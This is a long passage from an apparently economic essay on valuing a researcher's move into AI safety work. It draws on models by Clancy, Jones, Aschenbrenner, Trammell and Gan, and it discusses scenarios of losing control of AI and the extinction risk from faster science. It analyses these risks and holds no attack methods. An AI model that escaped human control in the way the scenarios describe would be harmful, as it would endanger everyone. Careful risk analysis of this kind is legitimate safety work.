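| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | $6.10 |
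| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.28 | $3.70 |

The bottom row assumes so much duplication that doubling research effort would speed up progress by only 17 percent. The return is still $3.70, because in that case each discovery greatly helps later researchers.

These results depend on how fast research effort has grown. Jones and Summers use 2 percent a year, the growth rate of the American labour force. If effort has grown at 4 percent, the same economic growth took much more research, and λ has to be half as large. With φ at 0, the marginal return drops from $9.00 to about $5.20. Studies of real increases in research budgets, including those of the US National Institutes of Health, have found high returns to the extra money, which is some evidence that the marginal return isn't close to zero.

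### The value of one researcher-year

Estimating the value of a person's work from a return per dollar requires knowing what it costs to employ and equip a researcher. Romer used $200,000 in 2001, which would be well over $300,000 in today's money, but many academics cost less than the corporate researchers his figure was meant for. Suppose a researcher costs $250,000 a year, of which $150,000 is pay and $100,000 is equipment and support. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, her employer can spend the $100,000 on something else, so that amount is subtracted from the loss.

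| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline return per dollar | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Investment needed to use new ideas | × 0.30 | × 0.40 | × 0.67 |
| Delay of 6.5 years | | | × 0.72 |
| Half of growth needs no investment | × 0.5 | | |
| Marginal return, with φ at 0 | × 0.68 | × 0.68 | × 0.68 |
| Growth missing from official figures | | × 1.36 | × 1.61 |
| Value of longer lives | | | × 1.36 |
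| Return per dollar | 1.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Value of $250,000 of research | $340,000 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Value of the researcher's year | $240,000 | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |

The low and middle columns leave out the delay because most of their cost is investment in machines, which firms make shortly before the benefits arrive. Multiplying the corrections together gives only a rough estimate, since some overlap. Still, the range of about $250,000 to $2.3 million covers most reasonable choices, and even its low end is more than twice the $100,000 used to value ordinary work.

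The range is for an average researcher across all research and development, nearly two thirds of which is product development. The loss would be larger for a star, since the studies of early deaths found that a star's collaborators also produce less afterwards. For the mathematician, the main adjustment is for delay. If her theorems take 20 years to become useful, they are worth about half as much as if they took 6.5 years. Even research as remote as pure mathematics may have some link to practical use. Jones and a colleague found that 80 percent of scientific papers cited by at least one other scientist connect through a chain of citations to a later patent, though such a chain doesn't prove that the patent needed the paper.

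### Counting the whole world

The calculation so far values American income. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023, revised 2024) counts everyone in the world and includes their health. Clancy measures well-being by the logarithm of income, so a 1 percent raise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A healthy year of life is worth 2 on this scale, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. He then expresses results in dollars given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which makes a healthy year of life worth $100,000.

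Clancy also imagines stopping science for a year, but he credits science with much less growth than Jones and Summers do. He puts growth from technology at 1 percent a year and estimates that a year without science would reduce it to 0.75 percent for one year. The slowdown arrives after 74 years, because he allows 20 for a discovery to lead to a technology in a rich country and 54 for the technology to reach the average person in the world. He discounts later benefits by 2 percent a year, because by then the world may have changed so much that past trends are no guide.

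The income part of Clancy's estimate is easy to reproduce roughly. An income gain of 0.25 percent is worth $125 a year to someone on $50,000, and $1 trillion a year across 8 billion people. If the gain lasts forever, it is worth $50 trillion at a 2 percent discount rate, but a delay of 74 years reduces that to about $11 trillion. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that the world spends about $360 billion a year on science, so each dollar returns about $31. His full model, in which the population also grows, gives $39. Better health adds about $30, for a total of $69, and he settles on around $60.

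At $60 of benefit per dollar, a researcher who costs $250,000 a year produces $15 million of benefit a year. Multiplying by 0.68 to convert from the average researcher to the marginal one gives about $10 million, and other plausible values give roughly $5.5 million to $14 million. This adjustment may be too large, because Clancy thinks his result is already close to a marginal one, since scientists have many good ideas they never get round to.

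The gap between $1.1 million and $10 million comes mostly from counting 8 billion people instead of one country and from using a lower discount rate. Which figure is right depends on the purpose. A catastrophe would harm people everywhere, so anyone who counts the whole world when estimating *S* has to do the same for *F*. Comparing a worldwide *S* with a domestic *F* would overstate the case for moving by about a factor of nine.

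#### When faster science is dangerous

Clancy mainly asked whether faster science might do more harm than good. He ran a programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to speed up science, and some of his colleagues worried that it would also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. In his model, a period of greater danger begins around 2038, and a year without science would delay it by a year.

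For the size of the danger he used a 2022 forecasting tournament with about 170 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and others were experts on the risks in question. From their answers he worked out how much engineered pandemics would raise each person's annual chance of dying:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
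| Added chance of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return per dollar of science, ignoring extinction | $68 | $48 |
| Chance of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future at which faster science breaks even, in years of present world welfare | 19,000 | 95 |

Even at the experts' rate, ordinary deaths offset less than a third of the benefits of science. To cancel those benefits entirely, the added risk of death would have to reach about 0.13 percent a year, somewhat more than the extra risk from Covid-19 in 2021.

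Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys everything that would have come later. On the superforecasters' numbers, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the present welfare of everyone on Earth, or 11 days. It also brings a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the whole future. The benefit equals the expected loss if the future is worth 0.03 × 625,000, or about 19,000, years of present welfare. On the experts' numbers, that threshold is 95 years. Clancy's simpler model of health gives higher thresholds of about 91,000 and 470 years, but the pattern is the same. Someone who expects civilisation to last a few centuries would accept the risk on the superforecasters' numbers but reject it on the experts'. Someone who expects it to last for millions of years would reject it in both cases.

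Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that the people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. Another is that experts in an earlier exercise predicted about 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one occurred. This missed prediction is weak evidence, since a true average of 2.75 would produce one attack or none about a quarter of the time. The tournament also had only 14 biosecurity experts.

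He estimates about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, but he declines to multiply this by the value of the future. His caution about long extrapolations is understandable, but it leaves the question open, because a 6 percent chance of a very large loss can outweigh a 94 percent chance of a modest gain. He also thinks that, in the dangerous case, faster science is as likely to lower the risk, by producing defences sooner, as to raise it. If the two effects are about the same size, they cancel out, and the answer depends on the ordinary benefits of faster science.

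For most recruits this hardly matters. Losing one number theorist has almost no effect on the risk from engineered viruses, so her *F* stays positive no matter how much the future is worth. For a virologist whose methods could help someone build a weapon, the danger might outweigh everything else, which would make *F* negative.

### Four jobs a recruit might leave

The ranges below are for one year's work. Those for finance and software are judgements.

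| Old job | Value of a year's work | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Academic science | $250,000 to $2.3 million in American income, or $5.5 to $14 million worldwide | Whose benefits count, and the discount rate |
| Capability research | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, positive or negative | Whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely |
| Finance | $50,000 to $300,000, plus the value of any donations | How much of the profit comes from other traders |
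| Ordinary software work | $150,000 to $300,000 | Pay |

#### Academic science

A scientist's departure costs her old field *b* × *F*, so replacement matters more when *F* is large. With *F* at $1.1 million and ordinary work at $100,000, each tenth of a researcher that the field loses after any replacement costs $100,000 a year above ordinary work. If the university refills the mathematician's post seven times in ten, as in the first example, the loss is $300,000 a year. If it never does, the loss is $1 million a year. Before accepting the offer, she could ask her head of department what will happen to the post.

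#### Capability research

Clancy left AI out of his study on the ground that companies, not universities, drive its progress, but his method of weighing income against lives also applies to AI. Suppose advanced AI will raise everyone's income by 10 percent, and faster research brings this forward by a year. On Clancy's scale, each person gains the logarithm of 1.1, or about 0.095. Suppose also that having one less year to prepare makes human extinction more likely. If extinction occurred, a person with 40 healthy years ahead would lose 80 on the same scale. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of extinction rises by 0.095 ÷ 80, or about 0.12 percentage points.

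That threshold depends on the size of the benefits. If AI doubled incomes, it would be about 0.9 points. If AI raised incomes by 10 percent and its arriving a year earlier also let each person live a month longer, it would be about 0.3 points. Counting future generations lowers it sharply, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a year's delay.

One researcher changes the date only slightly. Say that 10,000 people do capability research and that, because computing power also limits progress, 1 percent more researchers speed it up by only 0.2 percent. An extra researcher then brings the benefits forward by about ten minutes for each year she works. Ten minutes is still worth a lot when 8 billion people share the gain:

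| Rise in the chance of extinction from a year's acceleration | Value of one capability researcher's year |
|---|---|
| None | +$760 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | +$120 million |
| 0.12 percentage points | About zero |
| 0.5 percentage points | −$2.4 billion |

The inputs are invented, so the amounts are only illustrative. If companies and governments are slow to adopt AI, earlier inventions may bring the benefits forward by much less than ten minutes. But the sign depends on whether a year's acceleration adds more or less risk than the threshold, not on how many researchers there are or how much each one speeds things up.

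People who think work on making AI more capable adds little risk can point out that a researcher at a careful company may keep a careless rival from taking the lead, and that some safety problems can't be studied until more powerful systems exist. People who think it adds a lot reply that each company's progress pushes the others to hurry, and that research on controlling these systems needs time. No measurement settles this. Salaries can't settle it either, because a company will pay a great deal for someone who helps it take customers from a rival. Jones and Summers list such "business stealing" among the reasons private returns can exceed social ones.

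It is also hard to judge how fully a recruit would be replaced. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), the leading companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. Lilian Weng, for example, left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and reportedly rejoined OpenAI days later to work on AI that improves itself. Moves like hers leave the total amount of capability research unchanged. When a researcher leaves for a safety nonprofit, her company can hire from a competitor, but the competitor is then short a researcher. The total falls by a full researcher only if nobody enters from outside the pool, and some people do, including young academics now moving into industry.

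If *F* is negative, *b* × *F* counts in favour of the move. A funder can claim this benefit if the recruit would otherwise have stayed in capability research. The researcher herself should not count it as a reason to choose safety research, because she could also stop doing harmful work by taking an ordinary job. That job, not her old one, is the best alternative she gives up, so only *S* minus its value is a reason for her to choose safety research.

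The value of her old work and the value of her new work are also linked. If advanced AI is very dangerous, capability research probably does harm and safety research is probably worth a lot. If it is fairly safe, capability research brings large benefits and safety research has less harm to prevent. Someone who takes *F* from an argument that is optimistic about AI and *S* from one that is pessimistic about it is relying on two assumptions that probably aren't both true. It is better to do the whole calculation once for each view of the danger and then weight the results.

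#### Finance

A trader may earn $500,000 a year but add much less than that to the economy, if Murphy and colleagues are right that most of a trader's income comes from less astute traders. If a fifth of her pay reflects value added, her work adds $100,000 a year, about as much as an ordinary worker's. Trading firms can also replace most people over time, so the loss when she leaves is small.

The calculation can change if the recruit would stop donating when she moved. Suppose she has been giving $200,000 a year to AI safety organisations, enough to fund one post. By the earlier estimates, funding a post for a researcher who can already work alone adds 0.2 to 0.5 of a researcher, while recruiting such a researcher adds 0.5 to 0.8. Her move would then add between 0 and 0.6 of a researcher to safety research, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 if she had been giving nothing. If she would have given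 the money to buy malaria nets instead, the loss is whatever those nets would have achieved.

#### Ordinary software work

Pay is the best guide here. An engineer who earns $200,000 maintaining a payroll system probably produces about that much value, plus some benefit to customers that the company doesn't capture. The range in the table goes higher because some software work is product development, which Jones and Summers count as research and which other firms can copy.

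When the old job is worth no more than other ordinary work, *F* equals *E* and the term *b* × (*F* − *E*) is zero, so it doesn't matter whether the employer finds a replacement. The move is worthwhile whenever *S* exceeds the value of ordinary work by enough to cover the cost of training. Since the same engineers could also have gone to an AI company, a recruiter should ask which offers they had. An engineer who takes a safety job instead of working on a payroll system gives up about $200,000 a year. If the alternative was a capability team, nobody knows whether the value given up is positive or negative.

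## Valuing an extra researcher on AI risk with economic models

The missing input is *S*, the value of one more year of AI risk research. Nobody can observe it directly, but economists can estimate what a given fall in risk would be worth, and some have modelled how much money or how many scientists a society should devote to safety.

### What a lower risk is worth

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 drivers would each pay $100 for a road repair that removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and the repair would save one of them on average. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size when they write safety rules. It measures what people would pay to avoid small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

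The same reasoning gives a formula for *S*:

***S* = fall in the chance of catastrophe × number of people × value of a life**

If a year of one person's research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it is worth $3.4 million to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million per life. Clancy's scale values the life of a person with 40 healthy years ahead at $4 million, which makes the same research worth $32 million to the 8 billion people now alive. Neither figure counts people not yet born. The difficulty is estimating how much a year of research lowers the chance of extinction.

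### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used the value of a statistical life to work out what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. (This is Chad Jones, not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) In his model one average person stands for the whole population. She divides her income between consumption and safety, and at the end of a period of about ten years AI either kills everyone or doesn't. She should keep adding to safety until another dollar from each person buys a fall in risk worth only a dollar. At $10 million a life, that is a fall of one in ten million. Jones rearranges this condition as:

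**Safety spending ÷ consumption = elasticity of risk × risk × (value of a life ÷ yearly consumption)**

The elasticity is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by one percent. Jones gives what he considers low values for all three terms. He assumes a 1 percent risk over the next two decades and an elasticity of 0.01, so one percent more spending would lower the risk to 0.9999 percent. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times yearly consumption per American, which is about $56,000. The product, 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, is 1.8 percent.

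For a fuller answer, Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk. His baseline starts with a 1 percent risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP (the country's total output) would remove half of this removable risk, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

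| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

More effective spending can lower the optimal share, as in the fifth row, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the risk reduction. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The optimum averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. It was zero in 33 percent of runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Making spending one-fifth as effective as in the baseline is enough to bring the optimum to zero.

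Jones did not measure how well spending works, and nobody else has. In the random runs, he varied the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The average of 8.1 percent therefore reflects the range he chose rather than any experience of safety research. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" in his conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, but puts two question marks over the elasticity of 0.01. Lashkari adds that everyone knew what spending against Covid-19 meant, whereas it is less clear what investing in AI safety involves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that a planner would give up a large share of consumption to avoid even a tiny risk of extinction, but this finding does not establish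 how much safety that spending could buy.

#### A problem with the units

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP also costs more than the risk reduction is worth by a simple calculation. GDP per person is about $86,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years costs about $136,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person, about a quarter of the cost.

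The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, then sets the result against ten years of spending. His introduction avoids this problem by taking the $100,000 a person would pay to remove a 1 percent risk and spreading it over twenty years, which gives roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. If the model's units were matched in the same way, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline would return about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero, both in the baseline and in most of the random runs.

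That zero is no more reliable than the 15.8 percent, because both depend on the guess that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. The first few billion dollars could do far more good per dollar than that curve implies. The simpler formula still works after the correction, but its 1.8 percent becomes the total to spend before the danger arrives, which is about $1,000 per person, or $100 a year over ten years.

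### From dollars to researchers

Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and support, that would pay for about 620,000 researchers, compared with perhaps 1,100 to 3,000 today. Even the corrected lower bound of $100 per American is $34 billion a year, enough for 68,000 researchers.

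Jones's model describes spending, though, and using it to model talent raises several problems. The first is that pay would have to rise to attract more researchers. Paying 3,000 people $500,000 each costs $1.5 billion, so $310 billion would be a budget about 200 times as large. If all the money went on researchers and the elasticity of labour supply were 0.5, the field would grow only sixfold, and each researcher would cost about 35 times as much as before. With an elasticity of 4.5, the figure used earlier for supply after a decade, the field would grow nearly eightyfold and pay would rise by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows whether either elasticity would hold over such a range, but both calculations give far fewer than the 620,000 people that $310 billion would hire at $500,000 each.

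The model also leaves out *F*. A dollar of safety spending costs society a dollar of consumption, but when a scientist moves to safety research, society may lose work worth several times her pay. A country could also spend a great deal on safety without hiring many researchers. The 4 percent of GDP that Jones says the United States "spent" on Covid-19 was mostly lost business. The equivalent for AI would be delaying a profitable product, and Jones's slides from August 2025 list slowing down as one possible strategy.

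A more modest use of the elasticity is to value one more researcher in the field as it stands. Suppose 3,000 people work on safety for the ten years before a possible catastrophe, for a total of 30,000 researcher-years. If the risk is 1 percent and the elasticity is 0.01, another researcher-year lowers the risk by 0.01 × 1 percent ÷ 30,000, or 3.3 in a billion.

| Assumed effectiveness | Fall in risk per researcher-year | Value to Americans | Value worldwide |
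|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Jones's baseline curve | 0.06 in a billion | $190,000 | $1.8 million |
| Elasticity of 0.001 | 0.33 in a billion | $1.1 million | $11 million |
| Elasticity of 0.01 | 3.3 in a billion | $11 million | $110 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 60, though both use assumptions from the same paper. The middle row happens to match the earlier middle estimates for a year of ordinary science, $1.1 million in American income and about $10 million worldwide. So at a 1 percent risk, a year of safety research is worth about as much as a year of ordinary science if doubling the safety effort would remove about a thousandth of the risk. If doubling it would remove a hundredth, the safety researcher is worth ten times as much. The values also rise in proportion to the risk, so at 10 percent every figure in the table would be ten times as large.

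### Models that divide the scientists

A few growth models allocate researchers as well as money, which brings them closer to the mathematician's choice. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones models scientists who can work on ideas that either raise consumption or save lives. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and an extra year of life becomes more valuable. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, society moves scientists into lifesaving work and accepts slower growth. Clancy points out that growth does no harm in this model and only competes with safety for researchers.

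The results of all these models depend heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists describe with an exponent, γ (gamma). Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. Jones summarises a thought experiment in his slides in which AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. A society with γ at 1 would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction for that growth. With γ at 2 or 3, it would accept 2 percent at most, unless AI also lengthened lives by curing diseases.

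Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft he revised in 2020, made consumption itself a source of danger:

**Yearly risk = constant × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β**

*C* is the country's total consumption and *H* its total output of safety goods, such as secure laboratories or better locks on nuclear weapons. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β (beta) how strongly safety goods lower it. Some people produce both kinds of goods, and scientists invent better ways to make one or the other. When ε is larger than β, a bigger economy is more dangerous. If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, for example, doubling both consumption and safety goods raises the risk by 7 percent.

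If such a society always keeps the same share of its people in safety, the risk grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. It can avoid this by moving an ever larger share of its workers and scientists into safety, but only if γ exceeds 1 and ε does not exceed β by too much. The largest gap that still allows survival depends on how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.3 and research productivity is at the pessimistic end of the published estimates, survival becomes impossible once ε passes 0.45.

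The best division of workers in Aschenbrenner's model resembles Jones's spending rule:

**Safety workers ÷ other workers = (β × risk × *v*) ÷ (1 − ε × risk × *v*)**

Here *v* is the value of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The numerator is Jones's product, with β as the elasticity. The denominator raises the safety share because each unit of consumption forgone also removes some danger. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, *v* at 165 and the exponents above, about 5 percent of workers should be in safety, which is the present-day target in Aschenbrenner's simulation. The rule for scientists also includes terms for the growth rate of each kind of idea.

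In that simulation, society moves ordinary workers into safety first and scientists only later, and the whole shift takes centuries. This schedule suits AI poorly because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. It better suits a world that mostly needs more of the safety goods it already knows how to make. The evidence for the parameters is also weak. Aschenbrenner looked for data on what share of output goes to safety and found none he trusted, so he argues that ε is larger than β because risk and safety efforts have both grown over the past century.

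#### What Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the paper under the same title, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024). In the new version, technology advances by itself along a single path, and a planner decides only how much consumption to give up for safety. Scientists no longer choose between two kinds of work, so the model can't be used to estimate how many of them should move into safety work.

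The effect of faster technological progress on the chance of eventual catastrophe depends on whether the risk is a state risk, which comes from living with a technology, or a transition risk, which comes from developing it. Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose a state risk every year they exist. A society that progresses faster spends fewer years in such a dangerous stage and is sooner rich enough to pay for strict precautions. In a 2024 simulation, a leap forward of ten years raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent. For transition risk, the effect of speed is ambiguous. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running them all sooner doesn't change the total risk.

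In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further, objecting that much earlier work treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter from 2PM, took this as a refutation of calls to slow AI down. But it quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk when danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

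The result is also about speeding up all technologies together, whereas a researcher who moves from capability research to safety research changes the balance between the two. The 2024 draft gives an example in which only the dangerous part of technology speeds up, while precautions improve on a fixed timetable. If the danger grows with the square root of time, civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving for good. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero.

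The state risk that a delay would add can be partly calculated. In the comments on leopold's (2019) *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post announcing Aschenbrenner's first draft, Trammell used an illustrative figure of 1 percent per century for today's risk, most of it from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. At that rate, delaying advanced AI by ten years adds about 0.1 percentage points of other risk. If AI itself carries a 5 percent risk, the delay lowers total risk as long as the extra decade of safety research removes more than a fiftieth of the AI risk.

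The theory's prediction that richer societies choose to become safe also depends on γ. In the 2024 model, civilisation can survive permanently only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic studies that estimate γ to be above 1. But Lashkari collects estimates of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, and these imply a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. If those estimates apply, growing wealth alone would never make the modelled society safe enough to survive permanently.

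### Nobody is the planner

The models of Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that the world chooses its safety spending as one rational person would. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks this leaves out nearly the whole problem. In a passage that Buck quoted in the comments on leopold's post, he wrote that a single planner would never detonate nuclear bombs in war, and so would own none. Real governments own thousands because they fear each other. They also suffer only part of the harm from a global disaster. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if its government values only its own citizens, it counts about 4 percent of the lives that its safety research might save. A politician focused on the next election counts even less of the benefit. Fear of falling behind can also drive dangerous spending however rich a country becomes.

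Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that they assume optimal policy and that bad policy could overturn their result. They argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the gain from reaching a richer, more cautious society sooner. Shulman's examples suggest such a failure, since the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals through decades of growth. In 2019, Benjamin Todd asked Aschenbrenner whether the world's neglect of safety made direct spending on it better than growth. Aschenbrenner agreed that it could, but noted that a richer world stays willing to pay more for safety, while some safety spending has only a temporary effect. He made an exception for research, which can raise safety permanently.

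Shulman's objection affects *S* in two opposite ways. If society were already spending the right amount on safety, another dollar of research would be worth a dollar. Because it probably spends too little, the next researcher could be worth much more than she costs. But companies in a race may not use what she discovers. Jones told Gilson that each AI company sees little point in slowing down alone, since the others would carry on. In a race, a safety method that delays a company by three months is less valuable than one it can adopt without slowing down, and a recruit could reasonably choose her projects on that basis.

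### Where the extra safety work comes from

The cost of more safety research depends on what the people or machines would otherwise be doing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows this for computing power. In his model, an AI company starts with 50 percent of its computers on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI on the way. Gan takes these last two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are not estimates.

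Part of the risk at any moment grows with the time spent at each level of capability, and part comes from each step up to a new level. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both parts. A regulator wants to minimize total risk but can take only a limited amount of service away from customers and cannot delay any advance by more than 12 months.

Taking computers from capability research delays the later advances, while taking them from customers doesn't change the date of any advance. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each later advance, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. In the baseline, the gain in safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to danger, and a unit of computing taken from capability research cuts risk by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as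 productive as in the baseline, taking the unit from customers would cut risk more.

Delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computers that will be freed when capability research finishes. Which source involves the smaller loss therefore depends on what share of the company's computing customers could use at that point. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent.

| Share customers could use after completion | Risk cut per unit of lost service, taking from customers | Risk cut per unit of lost service, taking from capability research | Cheaper source |
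|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The threshold depends on the model's inputs. If the regulator is allowed to take more computing from customers, each further cut hurts them more, and capability research becomes the better source. Capability research also becomes the better source when research uses more than about 64 percent of the computers at the start, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. In the baseline, safety research that uses computing taken from customers and is concentrated early in the period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

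Some of this also applies to people. A safety organisation can recruit from capability research or from ordinary jobs, which correspond to the customers in Gan's model. Only recruiting from capability research might also slow the arrival of dangerous systems. The case for acting early seems to apply too, since the earlier knowledge is gained, the more dangers it can protect against.

Gan's numbers for chips do not carry over to researchers. A company can switch a chip from one task to another overnight, and the chip is equally good at both. A capability researcher can refuse to switch, may need months of training, and may turn out to be better or worse at safety research. In Gan's model, a regulator also fixes how much computing goes to capability research, whereas a company is free to replace a researcher who leaves, so her departure may slow capability research by only a small fraction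 of what she contributed. Even with chips, halving the share for capability research delays completion by only 4.1 months in the model, because the company's stock of computers keeps growing.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

So far *S* has included only the danger that safety research removes. Some of that research also makes AI systems more useful or powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Critics say it helped start the commercial AI race. Defenders answer that companies needed such a method and would soon have found one, and that safety researchers learned a great deal from systems trained with it.

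Lashkari also sees this difficulty in Jones's model, because most published proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how AI develops. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a rule before knowing how safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

A safety researcher who discovers a way to improve AI capabilities does less harm if others would soon have found it. If thousands of capability researchers are looking for the same improvement, she may bring it forward by only a few weeks. She can also keep some results private, but then other safety researchers cannot build on them.

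To include the effect, let *k* be the amount of capability research that a year of safety work produces by accident, as a fraction of a capability researcher's year. Then:

**Net *S* = direct *S* + *k* × value of a capability researcher's year**

The table combines the worldwide value of safety research, assuming an elasticity of 0.01 and 3,000 researchers, with the previous section's illustrative values for capability research. It uses a *k* of 10 percent. The right-hand column shows the *k* at which safety research does as much harm as good.

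| Risk from AI | Extra risk from a year's acceleration | Direct *S* | Capability researcher's year | Net *S* | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | $11 million | +$760 million | +$87 million | None |
| 1% | 0.5 points | $110 million | −$2.4 billion | −$130 million | 4% |
| 10% | 0.5 points | $1.1 billion | −$2.4 billion | +$830 million | 44% |

In the first row, AI is nearly safe, and most of the safety researcher's value comes from her accidental help to capability research. In the second row, a spillover of only 4 percent cancels her direct contribution. That row is a little implausible, because one year's acceleration accounts for half of all the risk. Someone who thinks acceleration is that dangerous probably also thinks the total risk is well above 1 percent, as in the third row. There, safety research remains worthwhile unless nearly half of it doubles as capability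 research. Projects differ widely in *k*. A company learns little about building a better model from a test of whether a model can help design a virus, while a method for making models follow instructions more reliably also improves the product.

Safety research can also lose part of its value because people take more risk once they feel safer. Suppose a company will release any model that it believes has at most a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. A new safety method cuts that chance for its current model from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The company then builds and releases a stronger model that brings the chance back to 1 percent, so customers get a better product but the risk is no lower than before.

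The model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft gives one estimate of how large this effect might be. A planner who is already giving up some consumption for safety will relax those precautions when technology becomes less dangerous. With the parameters of their simulation and the value of the future held fixed, halving the danger of every technology leads the planner to allow 32 percent more consumption, and the yearly risk falls by only 13 percent. A planner who has taken no precautions has none to relax, so the risk falls by half.

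When a planner who weighs everyone's interests relaxes precautions in response to safety research, the research is not wasted, because the extra consumption is a real benefit. A company in a race gives up safety partly for market share, which benefits nobody else. Some research instead encourages caution, because a test that finds a dangerous ability gives the company or a regulator a reason to hold a model back. Before counting the whole fall in risk as her own contribution, a recruit who works on making models safer should ask what her employer would release if she succeeded.

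## Using and checking cause-prioritization analyses

Economists have tried to put a value on *S*, and so have people working on cause prioritization, which compares whole problems, such as AI risk and malaria, by how much good extra work on each would do. Most published comparisons come from the effective altruism movement. Its career advisers at 80,000 Hours have ranked the world's problems for over fifteen years and now put losing control of advanced AI among the top three. If the mathematician reads there that choosing the right problem could multiply her impact by 100, she should find out how 80,000 Hours arrived at that number before she resigns.

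### Three ratios

The usual method rates a problem on its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a calculation, with "scale" and "solvability" as its names for importance and tractability. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the method, writes out the ratios:

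- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

The percentage solved and the percentage increase each appear once on top and once underneath, so they cancel:

**Importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra person**

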